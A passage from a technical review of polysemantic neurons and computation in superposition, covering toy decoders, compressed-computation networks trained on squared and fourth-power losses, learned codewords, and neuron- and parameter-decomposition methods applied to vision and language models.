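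*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes polysemantic units in sparse autoencoders to features that are often present together, whether or not the features are correlated. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to reconstruct another network's activations from a small number of active units. The decoder's features are independent, and so uncorrelated, at every ε, but the chance that two given features are both active rises from 1/4,096 at ε = 1/64 to 1/16 at ε = 1/4. The decoder results agree with the paper's argument, although it concerns a different kind of network.

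### The absolute-value task

In the absolute-value task, each input is the random projection of the difference between two feature vectors, so a feature can be positive or negative. The network has to output each feature's absolute value. These networks had 2,048 neurons.

Here the more monosemantic networks reached a lower loss. This is probably because a linear copy of the input is useless for this task, so only neurons that switch on and off can reduce the error.

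Even with a starting bias of −1, several of these networks remained largely polysemantic. The number of monosemantic neurons rose with the learning rate, as it had in decoders whose biases started near zero. Slower bias decay also raised it. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that this task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases leave the useful range too early. The inputs are also denser than in the decoder experiments. Each input is the difference of two vectors with about eight active features apiece, so about 16 features are nonzero, and a ReLU network needs to respond to both signs of each feature.

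Jermyn and colleagues propose pulling the biases towards a negative value throughout training to make the method less dependent on timing. In preliminary runs, this produced networks that were more monosemantic than those whose biases started near zero, but they had not settled how strong the pull should be.

In the remaining task, the network must output a second random projection of the features, which has only 64 numbers. The negative start again gave roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature across a range of learning rates. A network can therefore develop single-feature neurons even when no output corresponds to a single feature.

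### Why neurons are shared when there are enough of them

Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons. This fits the results between 256 and 512 neurons. It doesn't explain why networks with 1,024 neurons for 512 features became largely polysemantic at low learning rates, even though the same architecture could reach the same loss with a separate neuron for almost every feature.

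*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* explains sharing as the best way to divide a limited number of dimensions. It defines capacity by the features' directions before the nonlinear step. In the decoder, all of those directions pass through the 64 input numbers, so their total capacity is at most 64, or 1/8 per feature on average, however many neurons there are. By this count, features overlap equally in the monosemantic and polysemantic networks, so capacity can't explain the difference between them. If we counted neurons instead, we would expect no sharing, because 1,024 neurons are enough for every feature to have its own.

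The account also predicts that sharing is most favourable for features with high kurtosis, which are the rare ones in this task. As ε rises from 1/64 to 1/4, the kurtosis falls from about 113 to about 6, so sharing should become less favourable, yet the decoder's neurons became more polysemantic. The prediction is for networks that arrange their own features, so this result limits where the account applies but is not evidence against it.

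Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that neurons can come to share features even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Random initial weights can place two features on the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Their basic toy model stores features in a linear layer, has a ReLU at the output, and sees one feature at a time. An L1 penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed amount at each step, while learning to reconstruct a feature makes its weights grow in proportion to their size. The feature's largest weight therefore grows while the others shrink, until a single neuron carries the feature. If two features end up on the same neuron with opposite signs, the output ReLU sets the unwanted negative output to zero, so training doesn't separate them.

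With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, about 64 neurons should end up with two features each. There are 130,816 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/1,024 chance of starting on the same neuron, which gives about 128 pairs. Half of these have opposite signs. It is a coincidence that the decoders with a negative start have a similar number of polysemantic neurons, 65. Those neurons respond to most features rather than two, and their number follows the input dimension d.

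The toy model's mechanism also doesn't apply to the decoder, whose ReLU acts on the neurons themselves. A neuron with a positive weight for one feature and a negative weight for another stays off when only the second is present, so it can't represent both. The L1 penalty has opposite effects in the two settings. In a linear layer, individual neurons have no special role until the penalty aligns features with them, and some features then align with the same neuron. In the decoder, the ReLU already gives individual neurons a special role, and the penalty is largest for neurons that fire on most inputs, which are the polysemantic ones.

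The decoder fits well with the more general idea that starting conditions and training can leave neurons shared when they don't need to be. Changing the starting bias changes the kind of neurons that form but barely changes the loss. As Shi and colleagues point out, the capacity calculation describes the best arrangement, which training may not reach. In the decoder, several very different arrangements are about equally good, so even if training always reached an optimum, that wouldn't determine which arrangement formed.

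More recent experiments support both a shortage of neurons and training as causes of sharing, in different settings. In the networks of Kong and colleagues, splitting neurons raised the features' capacity, and accuracy rose with it. Accuracy rose most when there were few neurons for the number of clauses, and the gain shrank as neurons were added. The capacity account predicts this pattern when neurons are scarce, but these experiments do not explain why features share neurons when neurons are plentiful.

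Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 neurons on data from only 25 clusters. With ReLU, about 3,880 neurons were active, and 16% of them had weights aligned with the directions relevant to one cluster. With GELU, about 430 neurons were active, and 78% of them were aligned in this way. A cluster may need several neurons, so these numbers don't show exactly how much specialisation was possible. But both networks had the same number of neurons for the same task, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the large difference between them.

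## Experiment: networks with more functions than neurons

The decoders in the last two sections mostly had enough neurons to give every feature its own. If a network must compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, it has to either leave some out or use each neuron for several. Researchers call the second option computation in superposition. This is harder than storing features in superposition, because the shared neurons have to transform the values as well as represent them.

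### Absolute values

In an early example from 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input feature. Each feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing the absolute value of one feature takes two neurons. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 features without sharing neurons. The loss weighted each feature 80% as heavily as the one before it, so the first 20 features accounted for about 99% of the total weighting. To show how the computation was split among neurons, they drew one bar per neuron and stacked the sizes of its weights for each feature. A monosemantic neuron has a single block in its bar, and a polysemantic neuron has several.

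With dense features, every neuron had a single block. With sufficiently sparse features, neurons mixed several features and the network represented more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the same network contained both many neurons that represented one feature each, usually one of the most important, and a few that were highly polysemantic. Many neurons also had one large block and some small ones. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main feature, but its weaker ones come from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in language models show this pattern too.

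They also examined the weights of one network with only a little sharing and found that interference ran mostly in one direction. Suppose a neuron responds to feature A when A is positive and to feature B when B is negative. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and 1, each feature adds as much to the other's output as to its own. The trained network used unequal weights, such as input weights of 2 and −1/2 with output weights of 1/2 and 2. If A has value t, the neuron's activation is 2t, which adds the correct t to output A but also adds 4t to output B. If B has value −t, the activation is t/2, which adds the correct t to output B and only t/4 to output A.

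Interference from B to A is now small, and interference from A to B is very large. A second neuron cancels the large interference by firing when A is positive and pushing output B far below zero. The ReLU after the output layer then turns the negative total into zero. As a result, the network misses B whenever A is positive at the same time, which rarely happens with sparse features. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern twice in the network they examined. They left a few other weights unexplained, though they believed these acted as small conditional biases.

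The score r from the feature decoder would be misleading for such a neuron, because it tests every feature only at +1. At +1, the neuron responds to A but not to B, so it scores 1. If the test also includes −1, its responses to A and B are 2 and 0.5, and r falls to 0.8. Features that can be negative therefore have to be tested at both signs.

### One hundred functions on 50 neurons

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a simpler task, known as compressed computation, in which a network with 50 ReLU neurons and no biases must compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. When a feature is active, its value x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

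A network could give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the rest. For an ignored feature with value t, the squared error is t² if t is positive and zero if t is negative, so its average when the feature is active is

1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667

The other 50 features have no error, so the average over all features is 0.0833 per active feature. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06 and responded similarly to all 100 features, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

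The rank argument behind the interference floor shows that this result needs another explanation. Without biases, doubling a lone positive input doubles the output, so a 100 × 100 matrix describes the network's response to single positive features. With 50 neurons, this matrix has rank at most 50. Its squared distance from the correct matrix, the identity, is therefore at least 50, or 1/2 per feature. Averaging over feature values multiplies this by 1/6, which gives 0.0833 again.

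On inputs with one active feature, no bias-free network with 50 neurons can achieve a lower squared error than the simple strategy of computing half the features. Sharing neurons can at best match that error. This limit does not apply to the absolute-value network because a ReLU follows its output layer.

### A gain that came from the targets

Bhagat and colleagues traced the gain to a side effect of the architecture. The original network maps the 100 features to random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carries the input past the neurons and adds it to their output, and the network then reads each feature along its own direction. The target is x + ReLU(x), on the assumption that the residual connection supplies the x.

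It supplies x only approximately, because random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03. If the rows of W_E are the feature directions, the residual connection contributes W_E W_Eᵀ x, and the neurons have to make up the difference. Their real target is

ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_E W_Eᵀ

The matrix M adds a little of each feature to every other feature's target. Bhagat and colleagues confirmed that a single layer of neurons trained directly on these targets reproduces the original results.

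Adding the term M to the target makes the task easier. With M = 0, all directions in the 100-dimensional output space matter equally, so a network that can reach only 50 of them loses half of the total. M stretches some directions of the target and shrinks others, so the network can cover the 50 stretched directions and lose only the shrunken ones.

We can estimate the size of this effect, though the paper does not, by assuming a symmetric M with random entries of standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.03, the matrix I + M scales its eigenvectors by factors between about 0.4 and 1.6. The 50 smallest factors have a mean square of 0.58, so the error on a positive feature at full strength falls from 0.5 to 0.29. For negative features the target is no longer exactly zero, and a network that outputs zero for them has an error of 0.09. Multiplying the sum of these two errors by 1/6 gives a loss of 0.063,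 close to the 0.06 that the original network reached. The estimated loss is lowest at σ = 0.028 and rises for larger σ.

Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with σ between 0 and 0.08. The loss fell until σ reached about 0.03, then rose. With M = 0 and sparse inputs, the loss never went below 0.0833. A network trained with the mixing term and then fine-tuned without it returned to that level immediately, so the mixing had not merely helped training find a better solution to the clean task. The neurons' input and output weights also lay mostly in the space spanned by the 50 most stretched directions, with a sharp drop after the fiftieth. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars. This matters less for the main conclusion, because the rank argument gives the same limit without any training.

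Bhagat and colleagues also built a network from the mixing matrix M alone, by factorising it approximately into two matrices. The matrix that supplies the input weights has no negative entries, so positive features pass through the ReLU. This network's loss is below 0.0833 over a range of σ and depends on σ in a similar way to the trained network's. But its loss is higher than the trained network's, and its weights are less sparse. M is therefore enough to produce a gain, but the factorisation doesn't explain the weights that training finds.

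Reading the split from weights can be misleading, as this experiment shows. The shared neurons owed their advantage to a linear term in the targets. Being polysemantic did not let them compute 100 ReLU functions more accurately than 50 separate neurons could. Yet two results looked like evidence of computation in superposition. In the stacked chart of weight products, each feature's bar contained many bands from shared neurons and reached a height of about 0.7, and sweeps of single features gave similar curves for all 100 features.

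### Raising the exponent of the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which makes the target exactly ReLU(x). Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so an input had two active features on average. They trained one set of networks on squared error and another on the fourth power of the error.

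With squared error, the networks computed half the features almost perfectly and did not compute the rest. With the fourth power, they computed all 100 about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this by the coefficient of variation of the error across features, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. They found 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every exponent they tried above 2 (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8). The values varied by at most 0.003 across ten training runs.

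Their reason for changing the exponent was that higher powers penalise large errors more heavily. The theory makes this more exact. Take an input with one positive feature at full strength and a network that spreads its errors evenly. Let g be the gain, the slope of the feature's own output. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the interference floor makes the total squared leakage into the other 99 outputs at least g². The squared error is then

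(1 − g)² + g²

which is lowest at g = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Serving half the features also gives an average of 1/2, so on these inputs squared error has no preference between the two solutions. Inputs with several active features probably decide the matter, because shared neurons then make additional errors and separate neurons don't.

The fourth power treats the two solutions very differently. An ignored feature still has an error of 1, so the average for serving half the features remains 1/2. The leakage, however, consists of 99 small errors of about g/10 each, and their fourth powers add up to only about g⁴/99. The total is

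(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99

Its minimum is about 0.006, at g = 0.82. Raising the exponent therefore makes small errors on every feature far better than large errors on half of them.

The same calculation explains why the trained outputs fall short of the true values. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied each feature alone and found an average slope of 0.81 for positive values, which barely differed between features. They attribute the shortfall to interference. A smaller gain makes the active feature's output too low, but it also reduces the leakage into the many inactive outputs. The predicted slope is 0.82 if all leaks have the same size and 0.76 if they follow a normal distribution, so the measured slope is near the one that minimises the loss.

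### Codewords

In the network trained on the fourth power, most input weights are around −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. Each feature has large weights to 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a single positive feature is present, the neurons in its codeword switch on, and the small negative weights keep the others off.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a swap test to check that the codeword identifies the feature. They took the activations that one feature produces in its own neurons and moved them to the neurons of a second feature's codeword. In every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the largest output was the second feature's. A feature's identity therefore depends on which neurons are active and hardly at all on the exact sizes of their activations. The test doesn't measure whether the output also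 has the right value.

The output weights nearly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (cosine similarity 0.996). The pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes closest to undoing the input weights. Because codewords overlap little, the output weights read each feature mostly from the neurons that encode it.

Based on these findings, the network can be described by its codewords and three numbers: the input weight for neurons in a feature's codeword, the input weight for all other neurons, and the scale of the pseudoinverse. A network built this way has 1.13 times the fourth-power loss of the trained one. A network that computes half the features exactly and ignores the rest has about 28 times the trained loss, and adding a constant offset to the ignored outputs lowers this only to 26 times. A random network has 56 times the trained loss.

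The codewords still contain a good deal of information, since they specify which of the 50 neurons each of the 100 features uses. To test how much this choice matters, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned codewords with generated ones. They used random codes, in which neurons could belong to different numbers of codewords, and regular codes, in which every neuron belonged to the same number. They also reduced overlaps by repeatedly swapping neurons between two codewords and keeping any swap that did not increase the sum of squared overlaps. The table compares networks that use these codes with others that use parts of the trained network.

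| Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random code, 5 neurons per feature | pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Regular code, 5 neurons per feature | pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random code, overlaps reduced | pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Regular code, overlaps reduced | pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Learned codewords, two weight values | pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Learned codewords, two weight values | trained separately | 1.06 |
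| Learned codewords, every weight fitted | pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| All trained weights | pseudoinverse, substituted after training | 1.15 |
| All trained weights | trained | 1.00 |

A regular code with small overlaps does as well as the learned codewords, so the particular choice of neurons matters little. The amount of overlap matters more, because the largest leaks dominate the fourth power, and those leaks come from the pairs of features that share the most neurons.

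The remaining gap of 12% or 13% comes from details that nobody has fully explained. The large input weights vary, and forcing them to be equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted individual weights to a regular code, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much. The trained output weights also differ slightly from a pseudoinverse. This difference matters less than the 1.15 in the table suggests, since a network trained from the start with a pseudoinverse as its output layer reached 1.05.

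The network learned the same kind of code with the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions put back but still no residual connection, so the result doesn't depend on feeding the features directly to the neurons. A larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, with a coefficient of variation of 0.06. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether this larger network used codewords.

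### The split under the two losses

Changing the exponent from 2 to 4 changes the output from almost entirely monosemantic to entirely polysemantic. With squared error, each of the 50 computed features has its own neuron, and the 50 ignored features have almost no output to split. With the fourth power, every neuron belongs to at least ten codewords. A neuron that responds equally to 11 features has a score r of 1/11, or about 0.09, so all 50 neurons count as polysemantic.

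In the second network, the split doesn't explain how the output for a feature arises, because one group produces all of it. Codewords divide the output more finely. In a sweep of one positive feature, only the five to seven neurons in its codeword are on, and together they produce the slope of 0.81, with each contributing about 0.15 on average. Removing one neuron from this network should weaken about 11 features by roughly a fifth each, whereas removing one from the network trained on squared error would delete a single feature.

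The shared neurons here also differ from the 65 shared neurons in the monosemantic decoders of Jermyn and colleagues. The decoders' shared neurons had positive biases, stayed on for most inputs and acted as a linear map. The ones here have no biases and switch on mainly when one of their features is present. Both kinds give a straight line in a sweep over positive values, so the shape of the polysemantic curve can't distinguish them, but counting how many neurons are active during the sweep would.

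Neither network is better in every respect. Borobia and colleagues trained their own networks under both losses with one active feature on average. The networks trained on the fourth power had a mean squared error of 0.00119, 43% higher than the 0.00083 of those trained on squared error. The formula for squared error above predicts a 38% increase if the slope is 0.81. Computing every feature approximately increases the squared error, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a large error on one feature would do.

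### Independent networks and wider layers

According to Shi and colleagues, the original study and the two follow-ups share a senior author, so Borobia and colleagues provide a useful independent check. They trained 400 small networks, most with twice as many features as neurons. They tested these on inputs in which every active feature has the value 1, and counted a feature as detected if its output exceeded 1/2. With 50 neurons, networks trained on squared error identified a single active feature only 49% of the time, as expected if they ignore half the features. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error identified three active features exactly in every trial, and four in 84% of trials.

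They also calculated how well each network's input weights separate the features. For networks trained on squared error, the interference relative to gain was 19 to 32 times the floor, depending on width, because the directions of the ignored features are very short. For networks trained on the fourth power of the error, it was within 0.1% of the floor. Random codes also come close to the floor, so a second measure is more informative about learning. It is the number of active features at which a linear rule, applied to the neurons' inputs, can no longer determine the presence of every feature in every combination.

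| Neurons | Trained on the fourth power | Random code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.36 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 1.18 |

For squared error, this limit stayed close to 1 at every width. Training on the fourth power of the error produced a better code than a random one, but the relative advantage shrank as the layer widened. Borobia and colleagues trained all widths for the same number of steps, so the wider networks may not have finished improving. When they froze a random code and trained only the output weights, the limit stayed near that of a random code. The limit depends only on the input weights, so training can improve it only by changing the code.

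Their conclusion that the networks trained on squared error are almost linear depends on the choice of test inputs. They base it on the fact that only 4.6% of the neurons' inputs were negative, compared with 48.6% for the fourth power. But the test inputs contain no negative features. A neuron that serves one feature needs its ReLU only when that feature is negative, and during training an active feature is negative half the time. These networks would look much less linear on the training inputs.

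Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe a network that Gibson trained in 2026 on a different task. It had to report which features are active, giving a fixed output for each active feature whatever that feature's value. This network also learned binary codewords, and it again outperformed the designed networks. The same details remained unexplained, including unequal weights within codewords and a small deviation from the pseudoinverse.

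*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reports codes in networks trained to evaluate logical formulas. In these networks, a codeword belongs to a combination of inputs. To compute "x₃ and x₆", for example, both inputs connect with a weight of 1 to the same few neurons. Each of those neurons computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Adler and colleagues looked for this pattern in the signs of the trained weights and found it much more often than expected by chance. As the formulas grew, the networks could no longer fit the codes, and their accuracy fell sharply. The task, like Gibson's, has discrete answers, so codewords are not specific to the fourth-power loss.

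### Hand-built codes and limits on width

Theorists had designed codes of this kind before anyone found them in trained networks. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of inputs at once. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are active. One reads the AND of inputs 1 and 2 by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

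If only those two inputs are active, every neuron in the average has an activation of 1, and the reading is correct. Other active inputs cause errors. Suppose inputs 1 and 3 are active and input 2 is not. The neurons in the average that also connect to input 3 fire wrongly. If each neuron connects to a fraction q of the inputs, the reading is about q when it should be 0. A small q keeps this error low but leaves fewer neurons connected to any given pair, so the layer has to be wide enough for the average to be reliable.

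For a fixed number of active inputs, the required width grows slowly, as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, but it is still large in practice. For a million inputs, Shi and colleagues put the eighth power at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, before any constants or the allowance for accuracy. A million inputs have about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so this would be one neuron for every 20 functions. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width must grow roughly as the square root of the number of inputs.

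In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's trained codes, as in this construction, each neuron connects to a small subset of the features and each result is read from several neurons. But a neuron in the construction detects when two inputs are active together, while a neuron in the trained network responds to any one of its features. The proof also guarantees a maximum error for inputs of 0 and 1, whereas the trained network's inputs are not limited to those values and its error has no guaranteed maximum.

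Adler and Shavit showed in 2024 that such sharing also has a limit. Their argument applies to a network design that can compute any list of n pairwise ANDs in any order, depending on its weights. A list of n items has n! orderings, so specifying one takes about n log n bits. A network with k neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has on the order of k² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, k must be at least proportional to √(n log n). Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, with width proportional to √n · log n. These networks give exact answers when at most two inputs are active.

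The number of functions can therefore grow almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons, but no faster. Storing the answers takes much less space, since n sparse yes-or-no features fit into a number of dimensions proportional to log n. The quadratic limit applies only to designs that must handle every ordering, so a network that computes one fixed list, such as the 100 ReLU functions above, could need fewer neurons.

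Hänni and colleagues also proved that one can read every pairwise AND from the neurons of a suitable random, untrained layer, with an error that shrinks as the layer widens. So even if a researcher can read a function from a trained layer, training may not have put it there, and later layers may not use it.

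## Evidence from vision and language models whose features are unknown

Language models contain layers much like the one in the feature decoder. Most are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. An MLP consists of a layer of neurons and a matrix of output weights, so if we split its neurons into two groups, its output is exactly the sum of the two groups' contributions, as in the decoder. But without a list of features, we don't know which neurons are single-feature and which are shared, or which direction in the output corresponds to each feature.

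| Used in the feature decoder | Obstacle in a trained model | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| An input with one feature on and the rest off | A text or photograph contains many features, and nobody can list them | Inputs that strongly activate the unit |
| The score r | Its denominator is a sum over all features | A judge's view of how alike those inputs are |
| The line of exact recovery | Nobody knows the feature's true value | The original model's activations or outputs |

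A neuron's strongest activations show only part of what it responds to. Suppose a neuron without a bias has input weights of 1 and 0.3 for two features with values between 0 and 1. Its score r is 0.77, so it is clearly polysemantic. But the second feature alone never raises the activation above 0.3, so the hundred inputs out of thousands that activate the neuron most strongly probably all contain the first feature, and the neuron looks monosemantic from those inputs alone.

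The judge is often another language model. In the intruder test, it receives several inputs that activate the unit and one that doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. With five inputs, a random guess is right 20% of the time. A high score means the activating inputs look alike to the judge, but the model being studied may not use the unit. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several common evaluations.

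### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

If a neuron responds to two unrelated features, different neurons in the layer below may drive it in each case. *PURE* (2024) uses this idea to split a neuron in an image model into several "virtual" neurons. The method collects the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and estimates how much each neuron in a lower layer contributed to each activation. It then groups the inputs by these contributions using k-means, which sorts points into a fixed number of clusters, and treats each cluster as a virtual neuron. In the paper's example, one neuron splits into one virtual neuron for hairy dogs and another for mazes.

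K-means returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, so it would divide even a neuron that has only one feature. Starting from the strongest activations can also hide a weak feature, such as the one with weight 0.3 in the example above.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) rewires the network itself. A channel in such a network is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in an image. Take a channel that matters for two image classes. Let a be the input it receives from connections that serve only the first class, b the input from connections that serve only the second, and s the input from connections that serve both. The method inserts a layer in which three channels replace the original one. They receive a + s, b + s and s, and the next layer adds the first two and subtracts the third:

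(a + s) + (b + s) − s = a + b + s

The total is the same as before, so the network's output and accuracy don't change. This holds only if the three channels combine before a ReLU acts on them. With a = 1, b = −0.6 and s = −0.2, for example, the total is 0.2, but it would be 0.8 if each channel had its own ReLU. The method also requires knowing in advance which two classes the channel serves.

*DUNE* (2026) allows any number of concepts per neuron. For each input connection, it scores how strongly each concept relies on it. A group of concepts gets the connection to itself if the group's lowest score, multiplied by a margin ρ of at most 1, exceeds the highest score outside the group. Otherwise, all the new subunits receive an equal share of the weight. For example, if ρ = 0.5 and a neuron has two concepts, a concept that scores 0.9 gets the connection to itself if the other scores 0.3, but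 shares it equally if the other scores 0.6.

We can estimate how well such a rule would work where the features are known. A neuron in the feature decoder that responds equally to two features has an r of 0.5. The rule would split it into two subunits by giving each of its 64 inputs to the feature that relies on it more. With a random projection, each subunit would respond to its own feature at about 82% of the original strength and to the other at about 18%. This would raise r only to about 0.82, far short of the 0.999 that Jermyn and colleagues required. The projection spreads both features over all 64 inputs, so dividing the inputs by importance cannot separate the features cleanly.

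A negative bias could block the weaker response only if a ReLU followed each subunit, but then the subunits would no longer add up to the original neuron. The split should be cleaner in a deep vision network if some inputs come from neurons that serve just one of the two features.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights of a network instead of its neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component is a list with one number for every weight in the network, and the components add up to the trained weights. For each example, training selects the few components with the largest estimated effect and requires them to reproduce the network's output (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). The researcher must choose the number of active components in advance, and every component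 takes up as much memory as the whole network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* uses smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c measures how much of the direction v_c its input contains and outputs u_c scaled by that amount. A small auxiliary network estimates how important each subcomponent is on a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the network's output. The less important a subcomponent is, the more it can shrink, from not at all when g is 1 to completely when g is 0. Another penalty pushes all the importances towards 0.

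Testing random combinations of subcomponents prevents two kinds of false result. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so the method has to count both as important. Random combinations also rule out a lookup table that gives every training example its own component. Such a table would reproduce the outputs perfectly with all the other components off, but switching some of them on would make the outputs wrong.

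On toy models, the method mostly finds the expected answer. For a network that stores five features in two dimensions, the method used five of its 20 available subcomponents, one per feature. Their directions matched the true ones with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were within 1% of the true lengths on average, whereas the older method's components were about 10% too short. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix into the two-dimensional layer, the method found two more subcomponents, the smallest number that can add up to that matrix.

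The compressed-computation network, with 50 neurons for 100 features, is a weaker test because its developers didn't know the full answer beforehand. The method divided the input weights into 100 subcomponents, one per feature. It divided the output weights into 50 subcomponents that appear to act together as a single block, where the older method had found about 100 separate pieces. Too weak an importance penalty left many subcomponents active for each feature, and too strong a penalty broke up the output block. In a model with unknown features, researchers can't use the correct number of pieces to choose the penalty.

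These subcomponents divide the computation by feature, which complements a split by neuron. If a subcomponent of the input weights writes to only one neuron, then, judging by this subcomponent, no other neuron carries its feature. If it writes to six, those six neurons together form something like a codeword for the feature. One could therefore measure how neurons share features by counting the neurons that each subcomponent writes to and the subcomponents that write to each neuron.

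However, a sum of components cannot describe every kind of sharing. In their 2025 note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues consider a network that stores two features as opposite directions in one dimension and must double both, which a single weight of 2 does. Each feature needs the full weight, but two separate components of 2 would add up to 4, so the decomposition has to treat the two features as one mechanism.

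In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report that some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative. Their method, VPD, penalizes how often each subcomponent is important. This encourages VPD to break up such combinations where the weights allow it.

### Parameter decomposition in a language model

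Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. VPD removes random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents during training, and it also searches for the most damaging combination of removals and trains against it. Across the 24 weight matrices, it found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text.

The table gives the loss on held-out text when different parts of the decomposition replace the original weights. The last column gives the percentage of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

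| Weights used | Loss | Training compute matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

About 2% of the subcomponents at each position are therefore enough for a working model, but it predicts text like a much less trained version of the original.

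The decomposition is also fragile under deliberate attack. The divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, even though the search could alter only subcomponents to which VPD had assigned less than full importance.

A rough calculation shows why small amounts of interference can have such a large effect. About 9,770 of the subcomponents in use are unimportant at a typical position. Suppose each has the same small effect on some output, but with a random sign. Removing all the subcomponents whose effects share one sign would shift the output about 85 times as far as random partial removals typically do. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that complete robustness may be the wrong goal, because a search can exploit such noise even in a decomposition that most people would accept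 as correct. They have no definite answer to how much robustness is enough.

The results for attention layers show computation spread across a layer's heads, the units that researchers usually study. One head in this model's second layer mostly attends to the previous token. VPD attributed this behaviour largely to a pair of subcomponents with substantial weights in several heads, and removing one of them sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. The two were important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, although most of the decomposition is sparse.

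Bushnaq and colleagues also tried editing the model by hand. They changed a subcomponent that is active when the model completes emoticons so that the model would predict the letter "o". The edit worked, but adapters trained conventionally on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. Adapters trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers chose this task because it seemed to involve few subcomponents, so it is probably a favorable case for manual editing.

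### Replacing neurons with learned features

A transcoder is a wider layer trained to imitate an MLP. It receives the same input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum over learned units called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Each latent responds to one direction in the input and adds a vector along another direction to the output. The MLP's output equals this sum plus an error, so we can divide the output among learned features.

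This split doesn't show how the original neurons divide the computation, because a latent that imitates one monosemantic neuron can look the same as a latent that imitates six shared neurons acting together. The number of latents also depends on the size of the transcoder. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the size from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number in use grew almost in proportion, and they confirmed that the larger transcoders were splitting features rather than finding new ones. By contrast, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents as its available capacity varied eightfold.

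They also compared how closely the methods reproduce the model's predictions for a given number of active units. VPD did better when each method used its standard training objective. When the methods were trained on matching objectives, VPD no longer did consistently better, although its performance depended less on the objective it was trained on.

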